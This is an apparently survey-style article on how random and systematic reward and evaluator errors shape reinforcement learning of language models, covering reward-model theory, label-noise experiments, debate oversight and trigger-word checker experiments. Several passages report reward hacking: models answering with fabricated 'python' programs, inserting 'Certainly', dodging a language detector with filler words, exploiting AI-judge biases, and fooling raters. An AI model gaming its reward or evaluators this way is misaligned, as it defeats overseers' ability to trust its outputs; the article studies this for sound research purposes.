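El Mansouri and colleagues kept a KL penalty of 0.01 and trained every model for ten passes over the data. They reversed rewards independently for each response. In the results below, the false negative rate is always 10 points higher than the false positive rate. Their main experiments used Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GSM8K has grade-school word problems, and MATH has competition problems. The figures are final accuracies in percent, without the researchers' own correction method.

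| Model and test | No errors | J = 0.7 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.3 | J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 53.0 | 50.2 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | – | 34.2 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | – | 52.6 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | – | 24.9 | – |

The losses range from 0.2 to 30.7 points, and J predicts them poorly across models. At J = 0.3, Qwen3-4B lost 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost almost none. Llama-3.2-3B did slightly better with more noise than with less. The experiments used one fixed random seed, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

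The KL penalty is unlikely to explain these losses, even though El Mansouri and colleagues prove that it lowers the endpoint. For Dr. GRPO, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the starting odds of a correct answer by exp(J/β). With J = 0.1 and β = 0.01, that is about 22,000, enough to raise accuracy on a training question from 1% to more than 99%. With a penalty this weak, noise barely lowers the endpoint. The models more likely fell short because ten passes were too few for the weakened signal.

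Part of the loss may also come from training without clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can move the policy. In a separate 50-step test on Llama-3.2-1B, restoring either of two standard forms of clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points, but very tight clipping lowered it by up to 7 points. The test included no run with accurate rewards, so it doesn't show whether standard clipping helps specifically against noise or improves training in general.

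Other evidence suggests that random errors can lower final accuracy as well as delay improvement. Gupta and Joshi note that Egashira and colleagues mostly observed delay, but that one OLMo model in that study finished with lower accuracy when the checker marked half of the model's correct answers wrong.

### Why do random rewards sometimes improve a model?

Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for accurate rewards. The gain from random rewards is surprising because a reward assigned by coin toss has J = 0, so on average it shouldn't teach a model anything.

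Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question what such gains mean. In a review of several reinforcement learning papers, they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat alternatives that need no training, such as including a few worked examples in the prompt. They also list the paper's results for other uninformative rewards, including a 16.4-point gain from rewarding only the answer's format. If a model starts with a low score because it presents its answers badly, training can raise the score without improving its mathematics.

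Researchers have offered three main explanations for the gains from random rewards.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the accuracy gains from random rewards to clipping, which is how GRPO limits each update. If the limit lets a token's probability rise by at most 20% in relative terms, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. A token at 90% can never reach the limit, because a 20% increase would take it past 100%. Clipping therefore blocks more of the upward pushes on unlikely tokens, so random rewards strengthen what the model already tends to do, which raises accuracy if its usual approach is good.

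This is compatible with Rad and colleagues' equation, which omits clipping because its effect is small when the learning rate is small. At J = 0 the equation's main term is zero, so the small effect of clipping may be all that remains. That effect also complicates the idea that noise makes a model conservative. If a policy goes from choosing one of two approaches 70% of the time to always choosing it, in ordinary language it has become more like itself, but its KL divergence from the starting policy has risen from 0 to 0.36.

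**Contamination.** *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining and that random rewards helped it recall the answers. The researchers created RandomCalculation, a set of new arithmetic problems the model could not have memorized. On these problems, accurate rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. The researchers attribute the small gains from random rewards to learning the answer format. They also found that the prompt template used for testing can make the untrained model look worse than it is, which inflates the apparent gain from training.

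*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) disputes the clipping explanation. In its experiments, clipping made the models' outputs more predictable, but greater predictability alone did not improve accuracy. The paper instead points to how often random rewards reinforce wrong answers. A strong model writes few wrong answers, so few are rewarded by accident and training does less harm. The paper also argues that contamination can't be the whole explanation, because none of the training datasets it used appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources.

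In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give evidence that none of these is a complete account. They used two snapshots of OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers published snapshots throughout pretraining. One was from the end of general pretraining, and the other was from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun training on more selective data. Both learned from the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates each.

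| Source of the responses | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier snapshot | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later snapshot | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later snapshot | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later snapshot gained more from the same data. The number of wrong answers that received a reward can't explain this, since it was identical for both models. The test problems were synthetic, so memorized answers don't fully explain it either.

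In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. A snapshot that started at 20.5% accuracy reached 68.5% in its best run when the prompt kept an instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither setup had correct answers to learn, so the instruction must have prompted useful habits that training could strengthen. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities that a model already has but doesn't reliably use.

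The best runs make this look more effective than it is. When the later snapshot learned from the earlier one's responses, one run reached 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Choosing the best of 16 runs requires knowing which answers are correct, and the rewards lacked that information. Some of the average gain could also come from drift, because a model that starts at 13.5% has much more room to rise than to fall.

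These results concern rewards unrelated to correctness. Wrong labels taken from a model's own mistakes, by contrast, are systematic. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that training on such labels gave worse results than rewarding the answer format alone.

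## When do evaluator errors change the direction of training?

If evaluators mislabel every comparison with the same probability, and that probability is below one half, their errors weaken every preference without reversing any. But real evaluators find some comparisons much harder than others. If they are wrong more often than right on some kind of comparison, their labels train the model towards the worse response on those comparisons, however accurate the evaluators are on average.

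### Flip rates above one half

Let the flip rate depend on the comparison x, so that ε becomes ε(x). The formula for the observed preference keeps its form:

p̃(x) = (1 − 2ε(x)) p(x) + ε(x).

At a flip rate of 0.5, the labels split evenly whatever the true preference. At a flip rate of 0.7, a true preference of 90% for A becomes 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, so about two-thirds of the labels favor the worse response. A Bradley–Terry reward model then learns a reward difference of −0.66 between A and the other response, when the true difference is +2.20.

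Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) proved in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that, even when flip rates vary between inputs, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the clean labels if every rate is below one half, given enough data and a flexible enough model. The guarantee weakens as the highest flip rate, ε_max, approaches one half. A classifier's excess error on clean labels can be up to 1/(1 − 2ε_max) times its excess error on noisy ones, which is a factor of 10 when ε_max is 45%.

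Under this result, errors don't change which of two options is preferred, but they can change the size of the preference, which a reward model also learns. Suppose raters compare A with C and B with C. Without errors, they would prefer A to C 90% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The first comparison is hard to judge and has a flip rate of 40%, while the second has a flip rate of 5%. The observed preferences are then 58% for A and 68% for B. Trained only on these comparisons, the reward model ranks B above A, even though both flip rates are below one half.

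Menon and colleagues also prove that the order stays the same if mistakes are most common on close calls and become rarer as the true difference grows. They consider this a reasonable model of human labelling. This model fails when a difference is large but hard to see, such as when a program has a serious security flaw that few reviewers would spot.

The flip rate can also depend on which response is better. If raters reverse half of the labels that should favor a shorter answer, but only 10% of those that should favor a longer one, a 90% preference for the shorter answer is recorded as 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 46%. The majority preference reverses even though neither flip rate exceeds one half. Shuffling the order of the answers does not correct a bias towards length.

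An average error rate can hide a group of comparisons on which raters are usually wrong. If raters reverse 70% of labels on a difficult tenth of comparisons and 10% on the rest, the overall error rate is 16%. A reward model that can't distinguish the two groups learns a weakened preference in the right direction for both, while a more capable one that can distinguish them learns the wrong preference on the difficult tenth.

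### Learning a reversed preference

*When Human Preferences Flip* proposes a correction to DPO that estimates a separate flip rate for each pair. The estimate can use the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the policy, and the difference between the policy's scores for them. A pair with an estimated flip rate of one half gets no weight. Above one half, the update changes sign, so the model learns to prefer the response labeled as worse.

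The paper's simulations show what happens without a correction. A pair's features determined whether its label was flipped, so at a 20% flip rate, a recognizable fifth of the pairs had the wrong label. The table gives test accuracy for Pythia-1B, a small open model, trained on a version of HH-RLHF with unusually clear preferences. The second column, which is a calculation and not a result from the paper, gives how accurate the uncorrected model would be if it learned the reversed preference on exactly the flipped kinds of pair and those pairs were as common in the test set as in training.

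| Pairs flipped | Expected if the model learns the reversal | DPO | DPO with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 89.1% | 93.5% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 79.3% | 83.5% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 69.6% | 73.3% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 59.8% | 58.6% | 98.8% |

Ordinary DPO stayed within 5 points of the calculation at every level. In theory, flips at a constant rate would have left most of the rankings intact. The correction also helped larger models. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 65.0% to 78.9%.

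The correction did so well partly because it used only the lengths of the responses, and the flips in these simulations depended strongly on length. The labels alone aren't enough to determine the flip rate. An observed preference of 34% could come from a true preference of 90% with 70% of labels reversed, or from a true preference of 34% with none reversed. The paper's proof that the estimated flip rates converge assumes that the model already predicts the true preferences correctly.

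### How random oversights produce a wrong majority

Mistakes can be random for each rater and still favor the wrong response overall. Take two answers to a medical question, one more accurate and the other better written. A rater who notices the accuracy gap prefers the first answer with a logit, or reward difference, of +0.4, and so chooses it 60% of the time. A rater who misses the gap sees only the difference in writing and prefers the second answer by the same margin. If each rater has a one-in-four chance of noticing, the accurate answer wins

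0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 40% = 45%

of comparisons. Chance decides which raters notice, but missing the gap has the same effect as reversing the label, so this pair has a flip rate of 75%.

Collecting more labels makes the error more likely. When a single rater chooses the accurate answer 45% of the time, a majority of 101 raters chooses it about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 raters chooses it less than 0.1% of the time.

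The outcome depends on how many raters notice the gap and on how strongly those raters prefer the accurate answer. If their preference had a logit of 2, meaning they chose the accurate answer 88% of the time, that answer would win 52% of all comparisons even though three-quarters of raters still missed the gap.

The preference reverses because accuracy is harder for raters to see than writing quality. In the original preference, the accuracy gap contributes +0.8 and the writing gap −0.4, so raters who see both arrive at +0.4, while raters who see only the writing arrive at −0.4. A reward model trained on their labels learns a difference of about −0.2, the same as if accuracy counted at a quarter of its value and writing in full (0.25 × 0.8 − 0.4 = −0.2). If noise had weakened both to a quarter, the difference would have been +0.1, a small preference for the right answer.

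Statisticians know a similar effect as attenuation bias. When an analyst measures a predictor with random error, its estimated effect in a simple linear regression shrinks towards zero by the factor

variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the errors).

If the errors vary as much as the true values, the estimate is half the real effect. In a regression with several predictors, a badly measured predictor loses influence, and a well-measured predictor correlated with it can gain some of that influence.

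The formula assumes errors of this symmetric kind, so it doesn't apply directly to raters who overlook a gap. But a conscientious rater can produce the same shrinkage on purpose. If three-quarters of the variation in a rater's impressions of accuracy is error, the best estimate of the real gap is a quarter of the apparent one (assuming normal distributions). The rater is right to discount an unreliable impression, but the labels still end up favoring good writing.

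Distance from the starting policy is also a poor guide to safety, as these labels show. With β = 0.1 and even starting odds, a policy optimized on them chooses the better-written answer 88% of the time, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.32. If every rater noticed the accuracy gap, the policy would choose the accurate answer 98% of the time, and the divergence would be 0.60. The raters' errors therefore made the policy more conservative by this measure, but also worse than the starting policy.

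### Do networks see through biased labels?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Point 20 is that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The most accurate prediction of how people will rate a response therefore accounts for their mistakes, and a model that learns to predict ratings will predict high scores for responses that fool people. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized human ratings would kill the people giving them.

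Zack Davis questions this reasoning in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia finds the argument plausible as philosophy but can't reconcile it with experiments in which neural networks learned to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. If that result carries over to advanced AI, biased human ratings should cause a small loss of performance rather than a catastrophe. The dialogue ends as Doomimir is about to offer evidence against this optimism.

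In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept one correct label for each image of a digit and added copies of the image with labels drawn at random from all ten digits. Even with 100 random labels for every correct one, a network recognized 91% of new digits. Some of the random labels were right by chance, so the correct digit had about 10.9% of the labels and each wrong digit about 9.9%, and this one-point lead was enough for the network to learn the digits.

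Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the noise towards particular wrong digits, using twenty noisy labels per correct one. Accuracy was much the same as with uniform noise until the most common wrong digit was about as common as the right one, when it fell to roughly 50%, the rate expected from guessing between the two. They did not test a case where a wrong label was the most common.

This is the main reply to Simplicia, who mentions the condition in passing. Yudkowsky is concerned about responses that most raters misjudge, and the digit experiments suggest that a network would learn the wrong label for those. Comparisons also leave much less room for error, because the right response out of two needs more than half of the labels, while the right digit out of ten can lead with 11%.

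Rolnick and colleagues explain why uniform noise does so little harm. Random labels pull the network towards treating all ten digits as equally likely, which favors none of them, so the correct labels alone decide which digit comes out ahead. When they simulated an unlimited batch size, so that the noise averaged out completely, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased. They conclude that the noise shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. Skewed labels instead pull the network towards a particular digit.

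Ordinary training has a limited number of labels to average over, so even uniform noise increases the number of correct labels it needs. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten noisy labels per correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

The label noise in these experiments could depend on the digit but not on anything else about the image. No recognizable group of images, such as those in slanted handwriting, had mostly wrong labels. The experiments therefore did not include the input-dependent reversals that matter most for human raters.

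Part of Simplicia's argument still holds, because an error can be predictable without reversing what a model learns. If raters predictably mislabel 40% of 1s as 7s, a network trained on those labels should still usually answer 1. However, accuracy tests count only the network's top answer, not the 40% probability it has learned to give 7. A reward model passes the margins between such probabilities on to the policy, and unequal margins can put responses in the wrong order, as in the comparison of A, B and C.

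How far the pessimistic argument applies therefore depends partly on how often most raters make the same mistake. In the comments on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, someone writing as Doomimir suggests that raters might reward a falsehood that nearly everyone believes, or detailed citations that nobody has time to check. Adding more raters from the same population would not correct either mistake.

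Davis, writing as Simplicia in the same discussion, objects that a real model trained with pretraining, regularization and early stopping may not behave like a perfect maximizer. This is a good objection to the claim that learning from human ratings must be fatal. It is weaker against the claim that models learn their raters' mistakes, because a model can fit the most common label without maximizing anything perfectly.

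The digit experiments also leave out the effect of optimization. A digit classifier does not affect which images it receives, but a policy writes the responses that evaluators score. If training leads the policy towards responses that evaluators misjudge, errors that were rare at the start can become common.

### When an agent can seek out the errors

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) develops a theory of this problem. An agent moves between states, each of which has a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function turns the true reward into the reward the agent observes. The function is fixed for each state, so an agent that returns to a corrupt state sees the same wrong reward again. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

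Without some limit on the corruption, no learning method can be reliable. The rewards the agent observes might all be accurate, or they might be inverted, so that a state showing 0.9 is really worth 0.1. The agent sees the same rewards in both cases, so it behaves the same way, and the better it does in one case, the worse it does in the other. A policy's regret is the gap between the true reward it collects and the most it could have collected. Everitt and colleagues use the symmetry between the two cases to prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret of any policy.

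An agent can do badly even when errors are known to be rare. Everitt and colleagues construct a set of environments in which at most two states are corrupt, high rewards are plentiful and the agent can go wherever it likes. An agent that maximizes observed reward can still settle permanently in a state with the lowest true reward. So can a more careful agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true ones, because it has no way to find out which states are corrupt. If 100 states could be corrupt and at most two are, the worst-case loss approaches 0.99 per step, out of a maximum reward of 1. This is not a forecast, but it shows that a 2% error rate guarantees little when an agent can choose where to spend its time.

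They propose letting the agent learn about a state from other locations. The robot might learn about the shower while it is in the kitchen, where its sensor works. If at most q locations give corrupt readings and the agent can observe a state's reward from more than 2q locations, most of the readings must be correct, so a majority vote recovers the true reward. For example, three locations are enough when at most one is corrupt.

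The vote works because the error depends on where the agent observes from. If human evaluators misjudge a persuasive falsehood wherever they encounter it, every reading contains the same mistake, so the vote can't correct it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that errors by human supervisors probably require different assumptions.

### Asking again or asking something else

A 2025 post by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) applies the distinction between random and systematic error to debate, a proposed form of oversight in which AI systems argue for and against a claim while a person answers smaller questions that the dispute depends on. The post treats the person as an oracle whose answers vary at random, with a fixed distribution for each question. Asking the same question often enough overcomes the randomness, but if the person systematically gets a question wrong, repetition only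 makes the wrong result more certain, as with the two medical answers. The debate then has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

UK AISI explores a debate protocol for the case where people are wrong on a small share of questions but nobody knows which. The debater attacking the claim can choose up to that share of the questions and rewrite the person's answers to them. In theory, with unlimited debaters, the defender can win only with an argument that holds up no matter which answers are wrong.

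According to the post, that share is hard to measure. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer most of their debates into that 1%. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then give no protection, for the same reason that two corrupt states can ruin an agent in Everitt and colleagues' theory. A reader also asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions with no independent source of correct answers. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison.

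### When evaluators misunderstand what they see

Mistaken feedback can still be useful if developers know why the evaluators went wrong. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes rewarded the hand for hovering in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. They wanted the hand to grasp the ball and falsely believed that it had. A developer who knew what they believed could treat their approval as evidence that they value grasping, and then reward real grasps.

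In Lang and Forré's model, every behaviour has features, each present to some degree. A behaviour's true value is the sum of these features, weighted by how much the evaluator cares about each. The evaluator's score uses the same weights, but on the features the evaluator believes are present.

This could repair the example of accuracy and writing. An evaluator gives 1.2 to a polished answer they wrongly believe is accurate, and 0.4 to another polished answer they know is inaccurate. If the developer knows these beliefs, they can infer from the scores that the evaluator values accuracy at 0.8 and polish at 0.4. The developer can then lower the first answer's score to 0.4, which puts it below an accurate but plain answer worth 0.8.

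The method works only if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. If the evaluator believes that every polished answer is accurate and every plain answer is inaccurate, the scores show only that polish and accuracy are worth 1.2 together. Accuracy could account for all of that or none of it. Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the true value of every behaviour if each real combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator believes are present at some point. Scoring the same kinds of answer again would not add the missing variety.

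The basic theory assumes that the developer knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly and that the scores have no random noise. Lang and Forré relax the first assumption by showing that a different belief model can replace the true one if it is flexible enough to represent the same values and feedback, and if the feedback still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their work is theoretical and the proposal is preliminary. A wrong belief model could also lead a developer to conclude mistakenly that evaluators had been fooled, "correct" a sound judgment, and reverse a correctly labeled preference.

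## What happens in experiments when the errors are systematic?

Everitt and colleagues' proof covers only the worst case. Researchers have since tested more ordinary cases by training language models with flawed checkers and separately measuring the models' true accuracy. Checkers that wrongly reject good answers have mostly slowed learning, while those that wrongly accept bad answers have had much more varied effects, from no measurable harm to the loss of an ability the model already had.

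### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can generate endless problems of this kind and check them exactly, so the researchers could measure true accuracy even when they trained with a flawed checker. They trained each model for 500 updates with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Both models started at roughly 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with an accurate checker.

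The table shows each model's accuracy in percent on 500 new problems after training with a checker that made one kind of mistake.

| Checker's mistake | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails correct answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
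| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false negatives delayed learning. When the checker rejected a common format, the models stopped using it and then learned as usual. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so at first almost no correct answer passed. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic. A model can get around false negatives in this way only if some form of the correct answer still passes. If a checker rejected every answer to one type of question, the model would learn nothing about that type.

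The checker that accepted near misses was passing nearly all of the models' wrong answers by about the fiftieth update. Because almost every response passed, the advantages vanished and training stalled at whatever accuracy the model had reached. The "Certainly" checker had the same effect.

Qwen kept most of its ability despite the plateau. With 16 attempts per problem, the model trained on "Certainly" solved 90.0% of problems at least once, compared with 91.0% for the model trained with an accurate checker. The "Certainly" model could usually find the right answer but did not give it reliably. The model trained with the "python" checker solved only 4.0% of problems in 16 attempts, down from 86.2% before training.

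Egashira and colleagues found broadly the same pattern with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

### Why "python" did more damage than "Certainly"

Rewarding a word sometimes changed more than the wording of the models' answers. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then did the arithmetic much as before, but those rewarded for "python" began writing programs and making up the output. One such response gave −33.054 for the sum above, which equals 79.637.

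To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They take the responses that contain the trigger, calculate each one's advantage from its true correctness, and average the results:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all responses y that contain trigger t,

where A* is the advantage an accurate checker would have produced. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than the others.

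Suppose two of a model's eight answers are correct, so that their true advantages are +1.73 and those of the wrong answers −0.58, as in the earlier programming example. Now compare two phrases:

- "Adding these up" appears in both correct answers and two wrong ones. Its conditional advantage is (2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58) / 4 = +0.58.
- "At a guess" appears in two wrong answers and no correct ones. Its conditional advantage is −0.58.

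One checker wrongly passes answers containing "Adding these up", and another wrongly passes answers containing "At a guess". Each accepts two of the six wrong answers and every correct one, so both have a false-positive rate of 33% and a Youden's J of 0.67. But the first encourages a habit that goes with good arithmetic, while the second encourages guessing.

The researchers then ran about 60 experiments on OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. They chose phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's responses before training. Four of the results illustrate the pattern:

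| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The phrase "Reason step by" was common and correlated with bad answers. Rewarding it taught the model to repeat its instructions over and over without solving the problem. "Let me verify" had an almost equally bad conditional advantage but was less than half as common, and the model stopped using it as its arithmetic improved. The run that rewarded "Let me verify" ended about as well as training with an accurate checker.

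Phrases that tended to appear in correct answers caused plateaus even when they were rare at first. Reinforcing those answers also made the phrases more common, until the checker passed almost everything. A rare trigger linked to good work can therefore do more lasting harm than one linked to bad work.

Conditional advantage is hard to use in practice because it requires the true rewards, which a developer with a flawed checker lacks. It also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that ruined the base models did not harm it. But when the checker accepted near misses, the same model collapsed at most of the tested tolerances, while the base models only levelled off.

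### Why the initial error rate didn't predict the outcome

The checker that accepted near misses on either side of the correct answer led to a plateau. Egashira and colleagues then tested checkers that accepted near misses only above the answer, or only below it. These one-sided checkers accepted fewer wrong answers but led to worse models, especially with OLMo.

Suppose, for example, that the correct answer is 100 and the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110. A model that can't calculate precisely does best by aiming for 100. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, the model does best by aiming for about 105, so training pushes it to overestimate.

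Youden's J fails as a predictor for a different reason. In these false-positive experiments the checker passed every correct answer, so J equaled 1 minus the false-positive rate and could never fall below zero. In Rad and colleagues' theory of random errors, the share of wrong answers shrinks whenever J is positive, but with the "python" trigger it rose almost to 100%.

The theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, but here wrong answers containing the trigger word always passed and the rest always failed. Early in training, ordinary working gave the right answer about 20% of the time and so earned an average reward of 0.2, while a made-up program containing the trigger word earned 1. Training therefore favored the program, even though no correct answer ever failed. If 5% of wrong answers contained the trigger word at first, J would start at 0.95, close to perfect,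 and fall towards zero as more of them contained it.

Making the systematic error less reliable reduced the damage. When the checker accepted the "python" trigger only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 updates. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger, and training went almost as well as with an accurate checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends only on true rewards, so it does not change with the checker's error rate. A likelier reason is that correct answers eventually bring more reward than a trigger that sometimes fails. A model that answers 90% of problems correctly gets more reward than one using a trigger that works 50% or 80% of the time, but no model can get more than one using a trigger that always works.

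Some triggers are also hard for a model to produce. When the checker passed any response whose length fell within a certain range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and training only slowed down.

Checkers used in practice also differ in which errors they tend to make. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers for math answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. At least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. AI judges more often err by accepting wrong answers. In one test, an AI judge accepted about a third of the wrong answers. A developer who replaces a rule-based checker with an AI judge may therefore exchange errors that slow learning for errors that a model can exploit.

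Models do not always find such weaknesses. In one experiment that the survey describes, researchers built eight biases into AI judges. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, although all ten used the same AI judge. A judge's accuracy is still a rough guide to whether training against it will help. In a comparison of several judges, those with 81% accuracy or less made the model worse than before training, while those with at least 92% improved it.

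### When a model's own mistakes become its labels

Some developers train models without an answer key. The model answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. Suppose the correct answer is 48, and of eight responses, five give 42, two give 48 and one gives 50. The five responses of 42 get a reward of 1 and the two correct ones get 0, so seven of the eight rewards are wrong and J is −0.83. On questions where the most common answer is correct, every reward is right and J is 1.

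In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison to find out which features of such errors matter. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on generated arithmetic problems. They started from accurate rewards and added errors artificially, so they could separately vary how many rewards were wrong, how the errors divided between false positives and false negatives, and how closely the rewards followed the model's own most common answer.

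At the same overall error rate, errors tied to the model's own answers did substantially more harm than independent ones. Tying rewards to the most common answer strengthened correct updates when that answer was right, but did harm when it was wrong. False positives, which push the model towards wrong answers, also lowered final accuracy more than an equal amount of false negatives, which weaken the push towards correct ones.

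In a further experiment, Tan and colleagues trained the model on its own majority answers but used the true answers to repair some of the rewards:

| Errors repaired | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of false positives | 66.6% |
| 30% of false positives | 75.4% |
| 50% of false positives | 83.1% |
| All false positives | 96.0% |
| All false negatives | 74.8% |

Repairing 30% of the false positives helped about as much as repairing all the false negatives. This exaggerates the difference in effect between a single false positive and a single false negative, because majority voting produces more false positives. When the most common answer is wrong, at least as many responses give it as give the correct answer, as in the example with five 42s and two 48s. The controlled comparison is better evidence because it kept the total amount of error the same.

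Training on majority answers also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Its average accuracy on the arithmetic test rose from 41.5% to 57.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 89.2% to 60.2%. It gave its most common answers more consistently, including the wrong ones. The rewards can also become less accurate as this happens. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in roughly 260 steps while the average reward kept rising.

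### Wrong answer keys and an earlier claim of robustness

A wrong answer key can have a similar effect if its mistakes are ones the model already tends to make. *Spurious Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B entirely on answers that were supposed to be wrong, taken from the model's own failed attempts. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was within 5 points of the accuracy of a model trained on correct answers.

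In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang examined 20 of these supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software failed to recognize the right answer in a different form. They used GPT-5 Pro, checking software and manual inspection to remove 16.4% of the dataset, leaving 12,769 problems whose labels were very probably all wrong.

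They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned-up set of wrong answers. Compared with training on correct answers, this lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME competition problems, and 8.5 on AMC problems. When they mixed correct and wrong labels, the drop in accuracy grew steadily, from an average of 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%.

"Destructive" in the paper's title means worse than training on correct answers. The model trained only on wrong labels still did better than the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem. But with several attempts, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model, by up to 6.1 points. Its responses were also shorter than those of the model trained on correct answers.

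The contamination does not undermine every claim that reinforcement learning tolerates noise. It affected a dataset of supposedly wrong answers, not experiments such as Lv and colleagues', in which researchers reversed rewards at random. Zhu and Kang object to those experiments because most checkers in use follow fixed rules and so make the same mistake every time they are given the same wrong answer key.

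A developer watching the training reward could easily miss the problem. The model's average reward was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones, because the wrong labels were answers it already tended to give. Its outputs also became less varied sooner with the wrong labels.

Replacing the labels with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 did even more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. Rare chance matches may partly explain this. A model should almost never match a random number, so it should rarely change, but a single match in a group of 16 responses receives an advantage of +3.87 and pushes the model hard towards a wrong answer.

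Human mistakes can also reduce a model's accuracy. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 that contained errors. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on each version. Models trained on the original version were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate on a corrected test set. An error rate of 62% is extreme, and the mathematics results suggest that datasets with fewer errors would cause smaller losses.

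### Leaky tests that did little measurable harm

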